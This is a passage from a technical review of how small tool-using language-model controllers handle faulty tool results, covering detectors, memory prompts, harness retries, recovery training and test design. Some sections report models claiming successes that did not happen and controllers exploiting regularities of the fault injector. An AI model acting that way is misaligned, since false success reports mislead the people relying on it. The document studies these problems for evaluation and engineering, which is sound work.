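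The guidance sentences name the correct action, so these scores measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error by itself. The advice to retry is also dangerous when a payment may already have gone through. Woo and colleagues would limit that advice to lookups and calls that the service can safely repeat.

### Notes on suspicious results

A layer that looks for error messages can't react to silent faults. *Outcome Monitors* describes a program that can detect some of them by comparing each new result with regularities in earlier, correct results.

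The program first collects results from clean runs of other tasks and accepts a rule only if every example fits. These are some of the rules it can learn:

| Rule | Evidence required | Result that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A number is always positive | At least three examples | A price of −5 |
| A field takes one of a few values | At least four examples with at most eight different values | An order status that the shop never uses |
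| A field repeats an argument of the call | At least two examples | Details of a different flight from the one requested |
| Two numbers lie on a straight line | At least four examples with three different values | A total that no longer matches the quantity |

Learning rules from 400 ToolMaze tasks takes less than two seconds and needs no language model. During a run, the program checks each result against the rules. If the result breaks one, the program leaves it in place and attaches a note with the violation and a list of tools that could help. For the currency lookup from the invoice example, a negative exchange rate would reach the controller like this:

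```json
{
  "tool_result": {"rate": -0.90},
  "outcome_contract": {
    "status": "inconsistent",
    "violation": {"tool": "get_exchange_rate", "property": "nonpositive_value",
                  "path": "rate", "expected": "positive", "observed": -0.90},
    "admissible_recovery_tools": ["get_exchange_rate", "convert_currency"]
  }
}
```

The list contains the original tool and any known substitutes available for the task. The controller is free to ignore it.

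The main experiment used 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, each with a silent fault. Every run, with or without notes, used ToolMaze's warning prompt.

| Model | Completed without notes (of 80) | Completed with notes (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 23 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 | 25 |

Overall completion rose from 10.9 to 28.1 percent, and MiniMax M3 showed a similar gain in a separate test. The two DeepSeek models gained about as much when they could reason at length first. None of the five models is known to be small. Even with the notes, most runs failed.

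On another 80 tasks, the notes raised completion by 15 points, while a second language model that reviewed each planned call raised it by 3.75. The reviewer increased the cost roughly sixfold, and the notes increased it by 7 percent.

#### Why the notes worked

In another experiment with the two DeepSeek models, the note was a general caution that the program attached to every result, whether or not the result broke a rule.

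| What the controller received | Tasks completed (of 114) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 29 |
| A caution on every result | 30 |
| The same caution with a list of tools | 43 |

The caution alone had no measurable effect, so the gain came from the list. It made no detectable difference whether the note named the exact violation or gave a general caution, or whether it was attached to the faulty result or a later one. Those comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so smaller benefits are possible.

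This raises doubts about how much the detector contributed. In a related experiment, the controllers completed 33 of 114 tasks when cautions listing substitute tools appeared only on suspicious results, and 46 when they appeared on every result. ToolMaze's tool descriptions don't include which tools can replace each other, so without the list the controller has to work this out. Putting the substitutes in the system prompt might bring much of the same benefit. The detector does keep the conversation much shorter, with 80 to 91 notes per model instead of about 600.

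The results from τ-bench complicate this explanation, because the notes there described the violation and told the controller to verify the value without naming any tools. When the order status was impossible, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without notes and 20 with them. When the order total didn't match the payment, it completed 35 either way. A mismatched total often doesn't stop an exchange, so the notes could do little to raise completion.

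The rules would also miss the wrong price in the keyboard shop, since $236.86 is a positive number of the right type. They would catch an altered price in an order record, because the order's items would no longer add up to its payment, but a product lookup doesn't include a payment to check the price against.

#### False alarms and null results

On ToolMaze tasks with no fault, the controllers completed 74 of 114 both with and without the monitor. The monitor raised 16 false alarms in 14 of the runs. Five tasks passed only with the monitor and five only without it, so the equal totals don't prove that false alarms are harmless.

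In AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated phone apps, the monitor flagged a fault in all 32 runs of a held-out test, but the model completed 25 tasks both with and without notes, mostly because the faults hadn't prevented success. The monitor flagged 0.8 percent of real recorded responses from 427 public tools. Some of these were genuine faults, such as an error message inside a response marked as successful. Detection was much weaker in a later test with faults modelled on production incidents.

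### The model's uncertainty as a warning signal

A developer could examine how a result changes the model's probabilities instead of learning rules about results. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* measures this change with Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) on the retail tasks of τ²-bench.

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a tool result it didn't write. The *surprisal* of a result *x* is

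*S*(*x*) = −(1/|*x*|) log *P*(*x* | context),

where |*x*| is its length in tokens. The study computes *S*₀ with only the tool's schema as context and *S*₁ with the whole conversation as well. The difference, *G* = *S*₁ − *S*₀, is normally negative, because earlier messages make a correct result easier to predict. A result that contradicts the conversation should push *G* towards zero.

The study also measures the probability of each possible next action, namely 16 tools and a reply to the customer. It replaced one order lookup in three ways and compared each with the correct result:

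| Altered result | Surprisal given only the schema | Effect of the conversation (*G*) | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | Higher in all 53 cases | Higher in 45 of 53 | Shifts towards reading the order again |
| Another customer's payment method | No clear change | Higher in 30 of 37 | Hardly changes |
| Wrong order status | No clear change | No clear change | Sometimes shifts towards changing the order |

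The payment result depends almost entirely on whether the right identifier had already appeared in the conversation. *G* rose in 30 of the 31 cases where it had and in none of the six where it hadn't. The wrong status is more worrying because, at the injection point or later, it changed the most likely action in 15 cases. None of these changes led to a tool that would verify the order, and nine led to one that would alter it.

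The study measured the signals but did not build a working classifier. It never used the signals to make a decision, and it replayed a fixed sequence of actions, so it can't show whether more tasks would succeed. Ordinary code can also catch the faults that the surprisal signals catch. A harness can recognise an error message directly and compare a payment identifier with those listed in the customer's account. The signal would probably be absent for the false keyboard price with no correct price earlier in the conversation.

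### A memory of fallbacks and past recoveries

Chen and colleagues give the controller more information before anything goes wrong. Their *Bayesian Tool Memory* is a three-part block of text in the system prompt.

The fallback map lists tools that can replace each other, along with how their results differ. The recovery rules are Chen and colleagues' general rules for all nine faults, such as retrying a failed tool at least once. The estimates are the rates at which tasks still succeeded after a particular tool produced a particular error.

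Each estimated chance of success is *α*/(*α* + *β*), where *α* is the number of tasks that succeeded after the error and *β* is the number that failed. With counts of 6 and 4, the estimate is 0.60, and one more success raises it to 7/11, or about 0.64. The memory holds similar estimates for switching from one tool to another, some based on as few as six cases. The controller's prompt includes advice to retry if recovery on the same tool is likely, to switch if the alternative looks better, and to ask the user or hand over if both chances are low.

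These figures describe whole tasks, so they don't measure how likely the next retry is to work. A tool that controllers mostly use in difficult tasks will look unreliable even if every retry succeeds.

The table shows the pass rates on the 402 held-out retail tasks, without any retraining.

| Model | Memory | Working tools (%) | Faults, ordinary tools (%) | Faults, five extra tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
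| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Yes | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.3 | 33.3 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 57.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |

The 4-billion-parameter model's gain of 16.8 points, which held over five repetitions of the test, is the best evidence that extra context can help a small controller. Combining the memory with reinforcement learning raised the pass rate further, to 40.8 percent. The 8-billion-parameter model gained much less and was evaluated only once.

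Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of the memory on all 1,339 retail tasks with the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Contents of the memory | Pass rate under faults (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.2 |
| Estimates only | 24.9 |
| Map and rules, with uninformative estimates | 33.7 |
| Map, rules and estimates | 37.8 |
| Map, rules and estimates, updated after each task | 41.6 |

The map and rules matter most, but the test doesn't separate their effects. The rules may well do more than the map on the ordinary tools. With those tools alone, the memory helped more than when the model had five extra tools to switch to, and the average run grew from 10.3 to 12.8 steps, so the controller evidently gave up later. Persistence suits the injector, which never produces more than two random faults in a row on one tool, but it might only waste calls in a real outage. It also raised average token use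 in the simulation from 70,000 to 110,000 per run.

In the held-out results, the system updated its counts after each task, using the benchmark's grader to determine whether the task had succeeded. A shop has no such grader and may never learn that a customer received the wrong keyboard. Without updates, the gain in the table above is 14.6 points instead of 18.4, but that comparison includes the 937 tasks that supplied the original estimates and may be too favourable. A deployed harness could instead count how often a retry clears each error. This doesn't require knowing whether the whole task succeeded, and it measures more directly whether a retry is likely to help.

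The benefit also depends on the fault. The pass rate rose by 25.0 points in runs with server errors and by 20.0 points in runs with timeouts, but it fell by 4.6 points in runs with factual errors, from 33.8 to 29.2 percent. One possible reason is the rule to confirm every required field from tool results, which doesn't help if the result is false. The mix of runs may also have changed, because with the memory more runs get past an early timeout and then encounter a wrong value, including runs on tasks that the controller finds hard. A developer who adds such a memory should test silent faults such as factual errors separately, because the average pass rate can rise while the pass rate on those faults falls.

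### Faults that the harness can handle

Ordinary code can handle many explicit faults without a language model's judgement. If a lookup times out, code can repeat it more reliably than a small model can, and with less compute. If 5 percent of calls time out independently, two automatic retries leave one call in 8,000 unresolved. Real outages last longer than a single call, so the harness also needs a limit on retries and a pause between attempts.

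Agent frameworks already offer such features. For example, Google's Agent Development Kit has an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times. Woo and colleagues looked for controlled evaluations of these features and found none, so the division of work below is based on the experiments above and ordinary engineering practice.

| Fault | What the harness does | What the controller reads if the fault remains |
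|---|---|---|
| Timeout, rate limit or server error on a lookup | Waits and repeats the call up to twice | The number of attempts and any equivalent tool |
| Unreadable result or missing required field | Checks the result against its schema and repeats the lookup once | The result, with the missing fields named |
| Authorisation error | Doesn't retry | That a retry won't help, and any permitted alternative |
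| Renamed or missing argument | Doesn't retry | The tool's message and its current schema |
| Timeout on an exchange or payment | Looks up the record, or repeats the request with the same idempotency key | Whether the change went through, or that nobody knows yet |
| Value that contradicts another result | Keeps both values | Both values and a tool that could settle the question |

Schema checks are an easy first step against silent faults. In *Outcome Monitors*, a detector that used only the schema raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 13 to 21 completed tasks out of 80, compared with 25 for the learned rules. But an early version wrongly flagged 18 percent of clean results, compared with 1.39 percent for the learned rules, so a harness should not discard every result that fails the check. It can repeat a lookup with little overhead and then pass on the result it has.

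The harness must treat changes differently from lookups. If the service accepts no idempotency key and the record doesn't show whether a change went through, the harness should report that the outcome is unknown. A message for the keyboard shop could read: "The exchange request timed out. It may still take effect. Check the order again before sending another request."

Handling wrong but plausible values is still mostly up to the controller. Ordinary code can compare two prices, but the controller or the developer must first decide whether a second lookup is worth making. For an irreversible step, the developer can decide in advance by having the harness always fetch the price again from a second source.

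### Keeping the harness's recoveries separate

A better harness can make a controller look more robust even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose an injector produces 100 faults. The harness fixes 70 of them, and the controller recovers from 12 of the remaining 30. The whole system recovers from 82 percent of the faults, but the controller recovers from only 40 percent of those that reach it. That 40 percent doesn't measure how well the controller would handle all 100 faults, because the harness has already removed the easiest ones.

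To separate the two, a tester needs four sets of runs on the same tasks:

| | Harness recovery off | Harness recovery on |
|---|---|---|
| **Working tools** | The controller's ordinary ability | Any harm from false alarms or extra text |
| **Faults** | The controller's own recovery | The recovery of the whole system |

Comparing the two cells in the bottom row shows what the harness adds. The tester should use the bottom-left cell to compare two models, but the bottom-right cell matters more for deciding what to deploy, as long as both models use the same harness.

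Turning off the harness's recovery has to include turning off hidden features, such as retries built into the library that calls the service. A scripted controller that never retries is a good way to check this. If it recovers from a timeout when recovery is supposedly off, some other part of the system is repeating the call. Running the same script with recovery on measures how much the harness achieves without help from a model.

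An injector placed between the services and the harness tests the whole system, because each fault reaches the harness first. Placing it between the harness and the controller bypasses the harness's retries and schema checks. The log should therefore record every attempt to call the service separately from every result that reached the controller.

Retries can also change which faults occur. The fixed plan for the keyboard shop put a timeout on the first product lookup and a wrong price on the second. With automatic retries, the harness makes the second lookup itself, and the controller receives only the wrong price. Defining the plan by the controller's requests, with a set number of failed attempts for each, avoids this.

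If the harness adds a note or guidance to retry and the controller follows it, the diagnosis came from the harness, so the test doesn't measure the model's own judgement. A tester can measure that by also running the same faults with only the plain error message.

Replacing the whole harness or inference engine at once makes the comparison unreliable. Woo and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B passed 82 percent of the fault-free ToolMaze runs on their own engine but only 24 percent on llama.cpp. Anyone comparing the two engines under faults would have attributed much of that gap to recovery, even though it also appeared without faults.

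## Training small controllers to recover

Prompts, notes and automatic retries leave the controller's parameters unchanged. A developer who can change those parameters can also train the controller to react better to faults. Suitable examples are hard to find because the usual training records come from runs in which the tools worked.

### Why successful runs teach little about recovery

Supervised training makes the actions in recorded runs more likely. If none of these runs contains a timeout, the model gets no example of how to respond to one, and it may even lose a sensible reaction it had before. This may explain why the 3-billion-parameter model of Zhou and colleagues almost never made a correct second call after supervised training on clean examples.

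In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and the training strengthens the better attempts. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ the *advantage*

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group of attempts. Actions in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. With working tools, no attempt contains a recovery from a fault to strengthen. Adding faults doesn't necessarily help, because if every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, add that a negative advantage discourages the failed action without teaching a better one.

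Chen and colleagues tried both standard methods on their 4-billion-parameter model. On all 1,339 retail tasks, the pass rate under faults was 23.2 percent before training, 24.0 percent after supervised training and 23.0 percent after GRPO. They don't say whether the practice runs contained faults. The pass rate with working tools didn't improve either, so the model may have learned very little from either method.

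### Copying recorded recoveries

One approach is to add examples of recovery to the training records. For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) created more than 50,000 such runs from the tasks in ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use problems. A simulator injected an error at a chosen turn, and a program cut the run off there. GPT-5 then wrote the rest, using a dictionary of over 50 failures and their remedies. For example, the remedy for a 503 error is to wait and retry, and the remedy for a 403 error is to stop and report the missing permission.

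Each corrective step starts with the label "Recovery:", and the training gives extra weight to the text after it:

*L* = *L*(successful runs) + *λ* *L*(recovery steps).

Here *L* measures how badly the model predicts the recorded text, and *λ* sets the extra weight. About 80 percent of the runs contain a recovery, and the rest are clean runs included to preserve the model's ordinary skill with tools. Vuddanti and colleagues found that training on failures without the written recoveries taught models little beyond retrying once.

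PALADIN also responds to tool errors at run time by finding the most similar of about 55 stored failures and applying that failure's remedy.

According to the paper's abstract, recovery rose from 23.75 to 89.86 percent (89.68 in the results table). The baseline is Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3-12B without the training or the retrieval. The trained model may be a different size, because the appendix lists a 27-billion-parameter Gemma among the trained models. The only small model in the study is Llama-3.1-8B.

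The table shows the share of failures each model recovered from. In the "advised" column, a separate critic model flagged errors and directed a controller without PALADIN's training to a set of prepared remedies.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Untrained (%) | Trained on successful runs (%) | Advised (%) | PALADIN without retrieval (%) | PALADIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 21.8 | 49.2 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
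| Gemma-3 (12) | 23.8 | 32.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 37.7 | 33.5 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 (32) | 49.9 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

For the three larger models, training on recorded recoveries helped far more than training on records of successful runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it made no difference without retrieval (48.6 against 49.2 percent), assuming both figures come from the same test. If so, that model's whole advantage over ordinary training depends on being given the remedy at run time. The advised column also shows that a controller can often recover with advice alone. The most useful comparison, an untrained Llama with PALADIN's own retrieval, is missing.

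The test faults closely resemble the training faults. They come from the same seven classes of error and the same kind of simulator, in which GPT-5 generates the tool outputs. GPT-5 also grades the runs, using guidelines that list the expected recovery strategies. It therefore gives a controller credit for applying remedies that the controller learned from GPT-5.

Vuddanti and colleagues built a second test with errors that are absent from the dictionary. But the recovery rates they report for it are identical to those in the main results, so it is hard to tell how well the models handled new errors. They also report that PALADIN keeps 95.2 percent of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools, but with the same simulator and error classes. Llama showed a similar rise on prompts from another benchmark, from 18.3 to 73.3 percent, also with the same simulator and grader.

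Few studies measure how often a model claims a success that hadn't happened. The untrained Llama did this after 82.4 percent of failures, and with PALADIN the rate fell to 19.3 percent. The average run grew from about 2.3 steps to 3.1.

### Practising with faults switched on

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries out its own recoveries instead of copying written ones, so the reward determines which habits it picks up. Chen and colleagues used this reward:

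```text
if the task is completed:
    reward = efficiency * repetition
otherwise:
    reward = 0.3 * (required actions done / all required actions) * repetition

efficiency = max(0.3, 1 - 0.02 * max(0, steps - 12))
repetition = 0.5 after three identical calls, 0 after four, otherwise 1
```

A run that completes an exchange in 16 steps earns 0.92, while one that fails after two of four required actions earns 0.15. Without this partial credit, all attempts at the same task would have received the same reward on 38 percent of the training tasks, so the model would have learned nothing from those tasks.

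The repetition rule can penalize a correct call, because the injector can put two faults in a row on the same tool, and the third identical call that is then sometimes right halves the reward. Two explicit faults in a row should occur on roughly 7 percent of calls. The rule also fits this injector specifically, which never makes a fourth identical call necessary, whereas a controller may well need one when a shop's catalogue is down for a minute.

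The tasks became harder in five phases. The middle columns show how many tasks a retry could solve, how many required switching to another tool, and how many were impossible.

| Phase | Most random faults per task | Retry / switch / impossible (%) | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 / 0 / 0 | Average reward above 0.25 for three rounds |
| 2 | 2 | 80 / 20 / 0 | Switching rate and pass rate both above 25% |
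| 3 | 5 | 60 / 40 / 0 | The same |
| 4 | 5 | 40 / 50 / 10 | Hands over on more than half of the impossible tasks, in under 15 turns, without getting worse on the others |
| 5 | 5 | 30 / 45 / 25 | Training stops if the model hands over too often |

The model attempted each task 16 times, eight with faults and eight without. The prompt contained the tool memory described earlier, because an untrained model retries or switches successfully too rarely for the reward to strengthen those actions.

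Without a further safeguard, training collapsed within 25 to 30 rounds, and the repetition rate rose above 80 percent. Chen and colleagues prevented this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The penalty lets the model learn new reactions but discourages it from abandoning its normal behaviour.

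The table shows the results on the 402 held-out retail tasks. Each cell gives the pass rate before and after training.

| Model | Memory at run time | Working tools (%) | Faults, ordinary tools (%) | Faults, five extra tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No | 64.3 / 64.5 | 20.1 / 26.4 | 31.9 / 38.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Yes | 65.3 / 63.9 | 36.9 / 40.8 | 43.6 / 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.3 / 56.8 | 33.3 / 37.4 | 39.4 / 42.2 |
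| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 57.2 / 59.4 | 39.3 / 41.4 | 41.2 / 44.6 |

Training and memory together doubled the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the ordinary tools, from 20.1 to 40.8 percent. Most of the gain came from the memory, as training added 6.3 points without it and 3.9 with it. The changes with working tools are small and go in both directions, so there is no sign that the model lost ordinary skill as it got better at recovering.

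Chen and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter tests five times, so the 6.3 points are unlikely to be due to random variation between tests. But each model comes from a single training run, and a second run might have produced a noticeably better or worse controller. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains are mostly smaller.

With the memory in place, training raised pass rates most in runs with schema drift (12.5 points), factual errors (10.5) and authorisation errors (10.2), and least in runs with malformed responses (1.0). The gain on factual errors is encouraging because the memory alone had lowered that pass rate, although the controller may have passed without noticing the wrong value.

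Little of the improvement carried over to other domains. Without memory, the retail-trained model's score rose from 30.7 to 33.4 percent on airline tasks, from 13.5 to 15.0 percent on BFCL and from 19.3 to 20.2 percent on telecom. Those gains amount to about 16 tasks out of 584, three out of 200 and one out of 114, and any of them could be due to chance.

### Practising on other problems

Three other projects added different problems to reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on their own wrong calls. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced NoisyAgent, a method that uses unreliable tools and unclear users. Zhou and colleagues' method, ToolRL-DR, uses misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. Their benchmark, AgentRobustBench, was earlier called RobustBench-TC.

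Each project compared its controller with a version of the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so readers can see what the added problems contributed. For the comparison, Zhou and colleagues used a publicly released version instead of training their own. The NoisyAgent rows are simple averages over six domains.

| Method | Model | Ordinary training (%) | With added problems (%) | What the score measures |
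|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission-GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 20.4 | BFCL multi-turn tasks, working tools |
| Fission-GRPO | Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 40.9 | The same |
| Fission-GRPO | Qwen3-8B | 42.8 | 46.8 | The same |
| NoisyAgent | Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 25.9 | AgentNoiseBench, noisy users and tools |
| NoisyAgent | Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 32.1 | The same |
| ToolRL-DR | Qwen2.5-3B | 32.3 | 41.2 | Correct call after an explicit fault |

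#### The controller's own mistakes

When a controller makes a wrong call during Fission-GRPO training, an error simulator writes a message about it. The simulator is a 32-billion-parameter model that sees both the wrong call and the right one. The training program adds the wrong call and the message to the conversation, and the controller then makes several attempts to recover. These attempts usually differ enough in reward for the controller to learn from them.

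For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of finishing a task after an error was 5.7 points higher on average than with ordinary GRPO. Success without any error rose by 1.75 points. The gain also held when both methods used the same number of training updates. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, which use tools not covered in training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 37.4 percent, against 20.0 with ordinary GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter model barely improved there (7.8 against 7.0).

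Most of the gain over GRPO on BFCL came from the simulator's specific error messages. With one generic sentence in their place, the gain shrank to between 0.6 and 1.3 points, depending on model size. The messages are not supposed to reveal the answer, but the paper's example, "parameter status expects value OPEN", comes very close.

This method may not prepare a controller for broken tools. In training, the controller causes every error, so the right reaction is always to change the call. But after a timeout, it should usually repeat the same call. A controller trained only on its own mistakes might start altering correct arguments whenever a service is slow. Zhang and colleagues didn't inject tool faults into their tests, so their results don't show whether this happens.

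#### Noisy tools and users

NoisyAgent trains on failed calls, truncated results, misleading results and redundant details, as well as users who are vague, inconsistent or long-winded. Training begins without any of this noise. Whenever the success rate with one kind of noise comes within five percentage points of the rate without noise, the training program makes that kind harder and more common, up to half of all attempts.

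The method calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose six of eight clean attempts and two of eight noisy attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A single group of 16 would give every success an advantage of +1. Separate groups give a clean success +0.58 and a noisy success +1.73, so the rare recoveries count three times as much as routine successes. Chen and colleagues at Amazon put all 16 attempts in one group, but nobody has compared the two choices with everything else held equal.

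The untrained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 14.9 percent on the noisy tasks. Ordinary training raised this to 22.1 percent, and training with noise added another 3.8 points. Some of this improvement may reflect greater skill at the tasks themselves, and Chen, Cai and colleagues report that their method also improves scores on clean benchmarks.

AgentNoiseBench tests this controller mostly on familiar kinds of fault. Its classes of noise largely match those used in training, and several people worked on both projects. However, the training noise came from a different model and prompt, so the controller can't simply have memorised the benchmark's wording.

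#### No tool faults at all

ToolRL-DR is the clearest test of unfamiliar faults, because its training contained no faulty tool results. After the first call failed, the 3-billion-parameter model made the correct call 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.3 percent for the version trained on clean data. The two models' clean scores were nearly equal, at 64.3 and 63.8 percent.

The gain came from the model making a second call more often. Out of 1,194 tests, it made no second call in 240, down from 380. Wrong calls rose from 428 to 462, so about three quarters of the extra calls were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their training made the model more persistent, and the counts support this. However, the test mostly requires persistence, since a model whose first call was correct can simply repeat it.

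Before any of this training, the original model scored 37.1 percent after a failed call. The difference between that and ToolRL-DR's 41.2 percent is within the margin of error, so ToolRL-DR may mostly have avoided the damage that ordinary ToolRL training did.

### Recovery or familiarity with the injector?

A trained controller can score well by exploiting regularities in the fault injector, such as the limit that Chen and colleagues at Amazon set on consecutive faults. Testing on new tasks alone won't reveal this, so the tester also has to change the faults.

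| Check | Example in the keyboard shop | What a loss of the gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New fault types | Train with timeouts and wrong prices, then test with a renamed argument and an outdated order status | The controller learned reactions to particular faults |
| New tools | Inject familiar faults into flight bookings | It learned which shop tools can replace each other |
| New wording | "The catalogue did not answer in time" instead of "Error: request timed out after 30s" | It reacts to a fixed phrase |
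| New duration | Let an outage last for four calls, or for the whole task | It learned how many retries the injector requires |
| Clean control | Run the same tasks with working tools | It gave up ordinary skill for recovery |

The tester should change one thing at a time and run every check on the untrained controller too, because unfamiliar faults may be harder. Suppose training raises the pass rate from 20 to 40 percent with the wording used in training, but only from 20 to 25 percent with new wording. Three quarters of the gain depended on the familiar wording. Testing a third controller, trained on the same tasks without faults, shows how much of the remaining gain comes from ordinary practice.

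Chen and colleagues ran a partial version of the duration check. They allowed three faults in a row instead of two, and seven per task instead of five. The trained model with memory still passed more tasks, 41.8 percent compared with 21.9 percent for the untrained model without memory. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of memory.

The clean control needs more than a pass rate, because a controller can complete its tasks while repeating lookups that had worked, checking every price twice or asking customers to confirm correct data. The tester can count these needless retries and false alarms in clean runs before and after training. Harmless results that contain alarming words are useful test cases. A controller that repeats a lookup because the result includes "errors: 0" has learned to react to the word rather than to what the result means. Calls that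 change something need a separate count, because one needless repeat of a payment is worse than ten needless lookups.

With working tools, Chen and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took an average of 11.9 steps per task before training, 12.2 with the memory, and 12.3 with both. This suggests that training didn't cause many needless retries overall, although a few tasks with many retries might not show up in the average.

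If a system uses retrieval, as PALADIN does, the tester also has to remove the stored examples that match the reserved faults, or the system can look up the answer. The grader should check the end state and the messages to the customer, not whether the controller followed the remedy from its training data.

Finally, the whole training process has to run more than once. Suppose three runs with different random seeds improve the pass rate under faults by 2, 6 and 10 points. The average gain is 6 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −4 to +16, so even three runs would not show whether the method works.

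## Deciding whether a controller is reliable enough to deploy

Chen and colleagues' best 4-billion-parameter controller, which had both training and the tool memory, still failed 59 percent of the held-out retail tasks under faults. No shop would accept that failure rate, but it doesn't predict how the controller would do in a shop, because the injector was set to disturb 40 percent of its calls. A tester also needs to know how the score changes with *severity* (how often faults occur and how many can strike one task) and how severe conditions are in service.

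### How scores change with the fault rate

Chen and colleagues repeated the test at several fault rates, using the ordinary tools. The figures for working tools come from separate tests and are averaged over five repetitions.

| Clean calls (%) | Untreated model (%) | Trained, with memory (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21.6 | 43.8 | 22.2 |
| 80 | 35.3 | 56.0 | 20.7 |
| 90 | 49.0 | 61.4 | 12.4 |
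| 95 | 53.2 | 62.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 (working tools) | 64.3 | 63.9 | −0.4 |

The untreated model's losses don't shrink in proportion to the fault rate. With 40 percent of calls faulty, it lost about 43 points. A proportional loss at 5 percent would be about 5 points, but the model lost 11. One likely reason is that a single fault can be enough to fail a task, after which further faults in that task don't lower the score. Each score under faults comes from one seed and could be off by a few points, but a tester who scaled down the 40 percent result would still have been too optimistic.

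The gain from treatment is small when faults are rare. Linear interpolation between the last two rows puts the gain below 2 points when 99 percent of calls are clean. With working tools, the treated controller also used about 105,000 tokens per task, compared with 88,000 for the untreated one, so a team with reliable tools would use 19 percent more tokens for very little improvement.

The same trade-off applies to the notes on suspicious results in *Outcome Monitors*. At the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals, the notes raise completion by 11.25 points on faulty tasks and lower it by 5.26 on clean ones. If a share *π* of tasks contains a fault, the notes then help only when

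11.25*π* > 5.26(1 − *π*),

which means that *π* has to exceed about 0.32. At the best estimates (a gain of 17.2 points and no loss), they never do net harm.

The choice between two models can depend on the fault rate. Without training or memory, Qwen3-4B-Thinking beat Qwen3-8B on the held-out retail tasks when the tools worked but lost to it under severe faults. Chen and colleagues varied the fault rate only for the smaller model, so the rate at which Qwen3-8B overtakes it is unknown.

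Task length matters as well. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rejected 0, 10 or 30 percent of tool calls at random while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion parameters) filled gaps in course timetables. Performance fell noticeably even at 10 percent, especially on tasks with many gaps and misleading options. The paper presents the results as heatmaps without averages, and the course set has only one task for each combination of length and difficulty, so the differences between tasks could be chance.

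With working tools, this model averaged 156 steps per task across six kinds of planning problem. If each step is one call, a 10 percent rejection rate means about 16 failed calls per task, far more than would occur in a keyboard exchange. Yang and colleagues also tested models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, but did not test them with rejected calls.

### How closely invented faults match real ones

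*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* takes its mix of faults from 57,240 discussion threads in 1,774 public repositories of tool servers. In that mix, 71 percent are explicit errors, 19 percent are silent wrong results, and the rest are late or missing replies. The random faults in BENCH2ROBUST, the framework of Chen and colleagues, are fairly close to this, at 65 percent explicit and 35 percent silent.

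Faults in the threads were much more persistent than the random faults in BENCH2ROBUST, which never last more than two calls in a row. In the threads, 91 percent of faults were permanent and fewer than 1 percent were transient. Bug reports surely overrepresent persistent faults, since few people report an error that disappears on the next call. The study therefore uses its mix of faults as a stress test, not as an estimate of failure rates in operation.

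Real faults are also more varied than those in BENCH2ROBUST. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorts 833 threads into 73 types of fault, and a survey of 55 developers confirmed that all 27 of its subcategories occur in practice. The taxonomy includes problems with sessions and with cancelling a request, which BENCH2ROBUST doesn't imitate.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of silent failures in deployed systems. Wu runs a personal assistant on a single Mac, with about 40 scheduled jobs and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 as its main model. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

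In one incident, an encoding bug caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake stored the text "HTTP Error 400" where the next step expected notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face from this text, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest.

*Outcome Monitors* used Wu's incidents to test its detector on unfamiliar faults. Whoever wrote the faults had seen Wu's taxonomy but not the detector's rules, and wrote eight types for 80 ToolMaze tasks. The table lists Wu's five classes and how many of the derived faults the detector flagged in runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash (size not given).

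| Class | Incidents | Example from Wu's system | Derived faults flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1 | A standard text tool crashed on an invalid character and stopped a monitoring script for a week | 0 of 8 |
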